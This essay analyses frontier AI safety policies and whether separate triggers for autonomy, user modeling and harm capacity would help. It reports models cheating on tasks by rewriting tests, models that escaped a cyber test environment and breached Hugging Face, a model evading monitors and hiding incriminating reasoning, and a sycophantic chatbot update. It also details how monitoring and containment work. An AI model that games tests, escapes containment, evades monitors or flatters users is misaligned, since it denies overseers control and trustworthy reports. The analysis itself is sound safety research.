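Two of the newest models differ in how often they cheat on their tasks, which even three separate ratings would not show. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, and Epoch reported later that month that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. In early December, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests for cheating by AI agents. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%.

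A fivefold gap between models that are about equally capable is more likely to come from a difference in propensity than from general ability. Cheating takes some skill, because a model has to notice a shortcut before it can use one. But Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and neither is more capable than the two leaders. A different set of scenarios might change the exact figures, and a model that suspected a test might behave better than it would at work.

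Suppose a company gives two leading models the same tools and lets them repair software overnight without approval. The models would have the same granted autonomy and could do the same damage, and they might understand the company's engineers equally well. All three ratings could match even if one model were five times as likely to make a failing test pass by rewriting the test instead of fixing the code. The company would need to know about that difference before deciding whether someone should check the work in the morning.

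Developers could record propensity as a fourth score. *PropensityBench* (2025) is an early attempt to test for it in areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Developers could also leave propensity out of the profile and consider it when deciding whether a particular use is safe enough, as Google does. Google's approach has the advantage that good behavior in tests could not lower a model's rating for what it could do if it behaved badly.

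## Whether each property can be measured

A rating can trigger a safeguard only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. The test can be imperfect, but if two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it needs stronger protection, a company in a hurry to release it will be tempted to believe the team that says it doesn't.

### How METR measures autonomy

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known test of how much a model can do alone. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

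METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and times them on each task. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run code and other tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore those.

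METR then fits a curve to the results, much like the one Epoch uses for its index, but with human working time in place of a benchmark's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 should succeed at 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, would be about 48 minutes.

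The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown very fast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now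 finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

### Running out of long tasks

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of doubling, it would take about 13 months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top. If a policy had required new safeguards at 24 hours, evaluators could not have determined from this estimate whether the model needed them.

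The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do, and fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and it later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Longer tasks have apparently not solved the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

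Long tasks are expensive to make. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of professional work, and some of them may fail the task. METR therefore relies more on guesses for the longest tasks, as Cotra notes. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon today will become a 160-hour horizon in about seven months.

The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for differences between people. The doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or a little over four months of progress. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

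The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters less for today's models, whose time horizons are far beyond 30 minutes, but nobody knows whether there is a similar range among tasks of several weeks, where longer tasks are not much harder.

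So the trend is much more reliable than any one model's score. It is good enough for planning ahead, but a trigger has to apply to a particular model.

### Clean tasks and messy jobs

Unlike most jobs, METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. An accountant, for example, has to know which client always sends the wrong form, and a mistake may go unnoticed until the following year.

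OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its own staff's work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for running models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours on this work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

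The gap looks even bigger when the agent has to be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's results to the best models of September and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Some of the difference comes from comparing different models, and the ratio falls to 33 when Naam matches them. Although the comparison also relies on a conversion from Epoch's index and not on METR's own measurements of those models, a ratio of 33 is still too large to ignore.

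METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests for AI, and that METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

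Naam concludes that the famous charts are wrong. For a safety policy, I think the better conclusion is that different dangers need different horizons.

Breaking into a server is a fairly clean task because the attacker knows at once whether it worked. METR's long horizon may therefore be the better guide to how well an agent can carry out cyberattacks, while the short horizon is a better guide to whether a company can leave an agent in charge of its accounts.

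### Testing for manipulation

Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so it needs a way to test for it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked about public policy, finance or health with a model instructed to steer them toward a particular view or choice, and others read ordinary information without any AI. The researchers compared the groups' beliefs and behavior, such as how they invested in a simulated market or which dietary supplements they preferred.

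They also counted how often the model used manipulative techniques. It used them most when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behavior. The results differed between countries and subjects, and the model was least effective on health. How often it used these techniques didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded. An evaluator who only searched transcripts for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss conversations in which the model influenced people.

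Google's November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro included a smaller experiment of this kind, with 610 people. At most, the odds that someone changed their beliefs were about 3.6 times as high with the model as without AI. If 20% of people would have changed their beliefs without AI, about 47% would have done so after talking with the model. Google found no significant difference from its previous model, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

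The Shanghai AI Laboratory found more cause for concern in the 2025 edition of its risk report. It tested whether models could change the opinions of people and of other models, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. Most models were in the yellow zone because they influenced people effectively, and none reached red. The two laboratories tested different models in different ways and had no common standard for how much influence is too much. An experiment can show that a model changes minds, but evaluators still have to decide when that becomes a severe danger.

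OpenAI has no manipulation tiers because it considers the field too young, and it relies mainly on monitoring after release. Monitoring is reasonable for a campaign run from hundreds of accounts, since any single conversation may look harmless. It is less reassuring for a lonely user whose chatbot is slowly talking him out of seeing his friends, because there may be no campaign to detect.

### Months of conversation

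A typical persuasion experiment lasts one conversation, while people may talk to a companion app every night for a year. Small effects could add up as the app learns what persuades someone, or fade as the person gets bored with it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), one of the longer experiments, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. This doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause, because lonely people may use it more. The study measured well-being, not whether the model could lead someone to a harmful decision.

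The results of a longer test could be out of date by the time it ends. Two and a half months separated Claude Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6, so a six-month experiment might report on a model that two newer ones had already replaced. Researchers also can't ethically let a model try to empty someone's savings account, so they have to use small or imaginary stakes. People may be easier to sway under those conditions than with their own money.

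All of these experiments test influence, so a developer who wanted to rate user modeling would need a different test, such as the one in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). Staab, Vero and colleagues had models read comments by real Reddit users and infer facts such as the writer's location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

This test takes few resources to run, its answers can be checked, and it requires no deception. But it covers facts about a person's life more than their fears or current state of mind. Nobody has established what score would indicate that a disaster is likely, and a good tutor or therapist would also score very high.

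### Comparing people with and without a model

Harm capacity is easiest to test where the harm can happen inside a computer. An evaluator can build a copy of a company's network, let a model attack it, and see how far the model gets. Nobody can test a biological weapon that way, so evaluators use uplift trials.

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people with the skills of a plausible attacker and randomly assign some to use the model and others to use only the internet. Everyone gets the same task, which is either harmless or stops well short of a weapon. Graders then score the results, preferably without knowing who had the model.

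The trials have produced quite different answers, depending largely on whether the participants worked on paper or in a laboratory.

| Trial | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63% with the model and 25% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) | Solve biology problems on a computer | Novices with models were about four times as accurate |
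| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) | Carry out a series of laboratory procedures | 5.2% finished the core series with models and 6.6% without |

The laboratory trial is the most realistic and seems reassuring, but it had only 153 participants, and those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. People with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual procedures. A later analysis put the improvement on a typical procedure at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have been anything from slightly unhelpful to very helpful.

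In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the participants weren't getting everything the models could offer. A determined attacker with months to practice might get more. But a person who can answer questions about a procedure may still get it wrong in the lab, so the fourfold gain may overstate the danger.

Nuclear weapons are even harder to study. OpenAI points out that the information needed to build a working one is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. An uplift trial also tests a model only with the tools the researchers supply, so it has to be repeated, or at least reconsidered, when a customer connects the model to laboratory equipment.

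### When a company can't rule a threshold out

Companies have dealt with this uncertainty by taking precautions before a model is shown to be dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "high" in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

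The practice suits the tests companies have. OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about a pathogen probably can't guide a novice through making it, but evaluators don't know whether a model that answers them all could. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

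A rule of this kind can bind a company even though nobody can measure the exact threshold. However, some safeguards will turn out to have been unnecessary, and the model will refuse questions from legitimate biologists. The label also becomes less informative, because two models may both have ASL-3 safeguards when one is dangerous and the other has only passed every easy test.

The rule depends on having an easy-to-run test that safe models fail. Such tests existed for weapons knowledge for years, but there is none for persuasion, because even fairly weak models change people's minds. A company that had to rule out harmful manipulation might therefore have to treat every chatbot as over the threshold.

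### The automated-research threshold

A threshold can be in force for years and still be hard to measure. Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research repeatedly since 2024, most recently in April and July 2026. In the changelog for the July revision, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That revision dealt with an awkward case. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools double it again, so the pace stays the same. AI is then responsible for half of the progress. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, because the trend might well continue at the same speed. Someone more interested in how much of the research AI can do might have decided the opposite.

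To apply the test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. It then has to judge how much of any speedup comes from automation and how much from more staff or computing power. METR had good access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain. Outsiders know even less because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

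Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met in November 2026, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed in current models. Its policy allows this because the test covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. This wording lets a company prepare before the acceleration arrives, but it turns the test into a forecast. Another company with the same data could have forecast slower progress and said nothing, and outsiders would have had no good way to prove it wrong.

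Anthropic made the declaration anyway, which is some evidence that a vague threshold can work when a company is willing to act on it, but doesn't justify relying on one when a company is unwilling.

### What could bind today

Harm capacity is the property best suited to be a binding trigger, provided the trigger applies to a particular kind of harm and takes effect when a company can't rule the danger out. Biology and cyberattack have tests that can rule out danger from a weak model, and companies have already applied expensive safeguards on this basis. A single score for harm capacity in general would have no such test, because there is no sensible way to average the results of a laboratory trial and a simulated break-in.

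The time horizon could serve as a warning. If it doubles sooner than expected, a company should run its other tests earlier and check whether its monitoring can keep up. It would work less well as a binding trigger. A low limit, such as eight hours, would cover every leading model. Measurements near a high limit, such as a month, would be too uncertain to resolve a disagreement between the safety team and the people who want to release the model.

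A company doesn't have to estimate granted autonomy, because an engineer can look up whether an agent has permission to change live software, spend money or run overnight without approval. A rule that applies before anyone grants those permissions could take effect today, at least for agents the company runs itself.

User modeling measurements aren't yet enough for either kind of trigger by themselves. Tests of inference produce a score, but there is no basis for saying which score should cause concern. Persuasion experiments could support a warning, for instance if a new model changed people's minds far more often than the previous one did in the same experiment. They would need to run for months and involve decisions that matter to people before a company could reasonably use the results to decide whether to release a model.

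## What separate triggers would change

A company can already check which permissions its agents have and attach rules to those permissions. Such rules are worth adding only if they would lead the company to protect people in ways that its thresholds for each kind of harm don't already require. They might, because autonomy, user modeling and harm capacity mostly call for different safeguards.

### Safeguards for each property

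| Property | Safeguards | How they lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Permission limits, containment, monitoring, stop controls | People get more chances to prevent or interrupt a harmful action |
| User modeling | Limits on memory, limits on training from user approval, protection of minors, watching for influence campaigns | The system stores less about people's weaknesses, and its training does less to reward exploiting them |
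| Harm capacity | Blocking dangerous answers, vetted access, weight security | Fewer people who want to cause harm can use the dangerous abilities |

Suppose an agent updates a company's customer records overnight. A permission limit can stop it from deleting any. Containment, such as a closed environment with no internet connection, keeps a mistake from spreading to other systems. Monitoring is used to detect signs of trouble, and a stop control lets someone end the run.

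In August 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its most capable models when they use tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the first warning sign, so an agent might keep working for about an hour after that sign.

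An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so monitoring needs to be paired with containment and fast stop controls. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

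Containment also matters because monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The most direct safeguard for user modeling is to limit memory. A companion app that deletes its notes after a month can't build a year's record of what frightens someone. But a math tutor that did the same would lose track of a pupil's usual mistakes, so a company might restrict what the system stores instead of banning memory.

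In the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, models trained on users' approval began to single out the few simulated users who would reward harmful answers. A company could avoid training on user approval, or use it only if the trained model passes tests with vulnerable simulated users. It could also estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to minors.

Watching for influence campaigns doesn't fit as neatly under user modeling, because a campaign can work with little information about the people it reaches. A company should therefore watch for campaigns whenever a model is persuasive, even if its user modeling is weak.

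A blanket ban on profiling users would also remove some protections. For example, Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher-risk.

Developers usually start addressing harm capacity by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. When OpenAI tested its models with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's remaining 8.5% matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a company needs more than refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for misuse. It gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first,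 and planned to widen access for defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

Someone who steals the weights can get around all of these measures. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing.

### How Google matches security to the danger

Google already varies its recommended level of weight security with the danger, from 2+ for harmful manipulation to 4 for fully automated AI research. It also considers the drawbacks of tighter security. Google doesn't think the danger of manipulation justifies security that would greatly slow innovation, but it thinks fully automated research justifies exceptional security even if the drawbacks are substantial.

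The levels require different things of a company. Level 2+ may include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. Level 3 may add measures that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further and strengthen data center security.

Google also requires other safeguards at different times for different risks. For weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, it must judge the risk from a model's use acceptable before releasing the model outside the company. For automated research and misalignment, it must also do this before high-risk internal uses, because a misaligned model could cause harm without reaching a customer.

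This is close to distinguishing harm capacity from autonomy, and Google does it without scoring either. Anyone arguing for separate scores therefore has to find systems that Google's method would miss.

### Four systems and three ways to combine their scores

Suppose a company scores four systems from 0 to 3 on autonomy, user modeling and harm capacity. The coding agent works for days without approval, but only on small projects. The companion chatbot remembers everything its users tell it. The biology adviser knows a lot about pathogens but only answers questions. The generalist agent is fairly strong on all three.

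| System | Autonomy | User modeling | Harm capacity | Highest | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Companion chatbot | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Biology adviser | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Generalist agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The generalist looks like the safest of the four systems if the company ranks them by each system's highest score, but the most dangerous if it ranks them by the sum or product of each system's scores.

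Using the highest score assumes that each property is dangerous by itself and that the others don't make it more dangerous. Toh and Jain use this rule for their access tiers, and it reliably catches specialists like the biology adviser. But it would rate the generalist no higher than an agent that scored 2 for autonomy and 0 for everything else.

Adding the scores treats a point on any scale as equivalent to a point on another. If the biology adviser lost two points of harm capacity and gained two of autonomy, its total would still be 4, even though the company would now need to contain an agent instead of protecting dangerous knowledge.

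Adding the scores also treats every step up the scale as equally large. If each extra point instead meant ten times as much danger, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would stand for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The coding agent's total would then be 1,020, the companion and the biology adviser would get 1,011 each, and the generalist would fall from first to last with 300.

Multiplying assumes that harm requires all three properties, so a system that lacks one is safe. This resembles Aguirre's argument about the intersection of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and it makes some sense for loss of control, since a system that never acts without instructions is unlikely to escape anyone's control. (ISO 26262's sums behave more like products, because several of its steps are roughly tenfold.)

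Multiplying the ratings makes much less sense for weapons. The biology adviser scores zero because it can't act alone, but a terrorist can act on its advice. The zeros also depend on where the scale starts. If the company scored the same systems from 1 to 4, the companion and the biology adviser would get 8 each, the coding agent would get 16, and the generalist would get 27.

With separate triggers, the company can choose most safeguards without combining the scores. If a 3 on any property triggers the full safeguards for that property, the coding agent gets containment, monitoring and stop controls. The companion gets limits on memory and protection for minors, and the biology adviser gets blocking, vetted access and strong weight security.

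The generalist activates no trigger, because none of its scores reaches 3. But its moderate abilities might together be enough for an attack. For example, it might learn from an employee's messages that she is worried about losing her job, write to her as if from her manager, and use the password she sends back to damage the company's network.

The company could lower every trigger to 2. The generalist would then get all three sets of safeguards, but a simple stock-ordering agent that scored 2 for autonomy and 0 for harm capacity would need full containment too. A more precise solution is to keep the triggers at 3 and add rules for pairs:

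- If autonomy and harm capacity are both at least 2, the system gets the full safeguards for autonomy.
- If autonomy and user modeling are both at least 2, anyone who approves the system's actions must see a record that the system did not write.

Both rules apply to the generalist and to none of the other three systems. The company might want a third rule combining user modeling and harm capacity, since a model that is fairly good at both could help a fraudster choose victims. Three properties make three pairs, but adding persuasion and propensity would make ten, and somebody would have to justify a rule for each.

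A safety case could address combinations that no rule was written for, because it covers the whole system at once. The structured documents that OpenAI wants for its frontier training runs could partly serve this purpose.

Thresholds set by kind of harm would handle the biology adviser as well as separate triggers would. They would probably require nothing for the coding agent, whose harm capacity is too low, and OpenAI's thresholds would require nothing for the companion. Separate triggers would make the most difference for these two systems. But neither is likely to kill thousands of people, so a company could also protect against them through its ordinary product rules.

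### The Hugging Face incident and Astra

In mid-2026, several OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that it had reduced their refusals for the test.

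OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives Sol's cybersecurity rating as "high", a level at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release but not during development. The incident happened in an internal test, where a rule tied to release offered the least protection.

A trigger based on granted autonomy could have required tight containment and constant monitoring for any agent with tools, whatever its cyber rating. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Pachocki said OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A trigger based on measured ability could have repeated this mistake, but one based on granted autonomy depends on the model's tools and permissions, which don't have to be estimated.

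OpenAI had already tried to isolate the models, but they got past the controls. A separate trigger would have prevented the incident only if it had led to stronger containment, or to monitoring that stopped the models in time. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for its released products and concluded they would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had good enough safeguards but was not using them in the original internal test. A rule that covered internal tests could have fixed that under any of the rating systems.

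Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it restarted the work, it added stronger isolation and new monitoring rules.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It applies its strictest containment to work with Astra and to all other cyber-related work. Monitoring therefore depends on general capability and tool access, while much of the containment depends on the danger of cyberattack. The tool-access condition is close to a trigger for granted autonomy, although OpenAI does not use an autonomy score.

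OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organizes safeguards by the stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in closed environments. When it starts using them internally, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and after outside release it protects against misuse and misalignment. For the Hugging Face incident, organizing safeguards by stage seems at least as useful as separating the three properties, because the gap was in the testing stage.

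Separate ratings would probably have changed little for Astra. OpenAI's definition of "critical" for cybersecurity already requires a model to act with little human help, so a model must be strong in both autonomy and harm capacity to meet it. OpenAI also planned separately for malicious users and for unauthorized actions by the model. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its tool use, and required it to pass an alignment test before anyone could use it internally. High scores for autonomy and harm capacity would have triggered much the same safeguards.

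Astra and Sol also differ in propensity, which a three-part profile leaves out. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident, giving models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Yet a profile of autonomy and harm capacity would rate Astra as more dangerous.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

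OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework on April 15, 2025. Ten days later, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and could feed their anger or encourage rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the update.

OpenAI said in May that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

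OpenAI's old persuasion score would probably not have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update. The score mainly measured whether a model could change people's political views, and a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without doing that. A score for how well GPT-4o understood its users might not have helped either, because the update seems to have changed how the model treated people more than what it could infer about them.

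A trigger based on the training method would have had a better chance of catching the problem. If OpenAI had required any model trained on users' approval to pass tests for flattery and for its treatment of vulnerable people, it would have had to build the missing tests before releasing the update. The company decided afterward that such problems should block a release. The episode therefore supports one of the safeguards for user modeling, but OpenAI could have required it without giving the model a score.

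### Young users of companion chatbots

In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots and that the company had failed to protect him. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide.

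A lawsuit doesn't establish what caused a death, and OpenAI has denied responsibility. But OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists further protections for teenagers from October 2026.

Frontier safety policies would not have covered either death, because they address disasters with many victims and Character.AI was not one of the frontier developers that publish them. Adding a user-modeling score would not have changed that unless the policies also covered serious harm to individuals and regulators required similar policies from companies that build companion apps on less advanced models.

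The companies also didn't need a score to know that teenagers were using their chatbots and confiding in them. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. These duties depend on the kind of product and the user's age, not on a score.

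A rating could still be useful where the risk is less obvious. A company might sell a homework helper that remembers each pupil's worries, and some pupils might come to treat it as a friend. If the company reviewed what the system remembers and infers about pupils, it could notice the risk before anyone is harmed.

### What separate triggers would cost

A company with separate triggers would have to review an agent's permissions whenever they changed and study for months how its chatbots affected people, in addition to its existing tests for weapons and cyberattack. Some of the safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

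Customers would also bear some of the burden. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits will also keep some government agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own security weaknesses. Such interruptions may be worthwhile for a model that can break into well-protected systems. If autonomy alone triggered the same safeguards, a shop's ordering agent might stop overnight because a monitor had misread an invoice.

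One low score in a profile might reassure people too much. A manager might see the biology adviser's zero for autonomy and decide that the adviser needs little protection, even though a customer could connect it to an agent that acts on its advice. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it underestimated the model that escaped and did not monitor it. Scoring each property separately gives a company more chances to make this mistake.

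Separate triggers would also give companies a reason to keep each score just below its threshold. If the full safeguards start at 3, a company avoiding them all will end up with something like the generalist, which scores 2 on everything. It might also split an agent into several weaker ones and rate them separately, although ExxonMobil found that agents working together can reach a higher level than any of them alone.

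Rating the combined system would prevent the second trick. To counter the first, a company could start a closer review before a model reaches the threshold, as Google does with its alert thresholds. Toh and Jain suggest that a system could be placed in the next higher tier until its developer supplies evidence that it is safe. A developer would then gain less by leaving a borderline result unresolved.

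Some safeguards address risks from several properties at once, which would make separate triggers less useful. Google says that weight security generally helps against both misuse and misalignment, since the same measures can stop a thief from taking a model and a model from copying itself elsewhere. Suppose a model's autonomy calls for security level 2+ and its ability to automate research calls for level 4. The company has to meet level 4 anyway, so the autonomy score doesn't change how it protects the weights. The score could still affect which actions need a person's approval and how quickly someone can stop the model.
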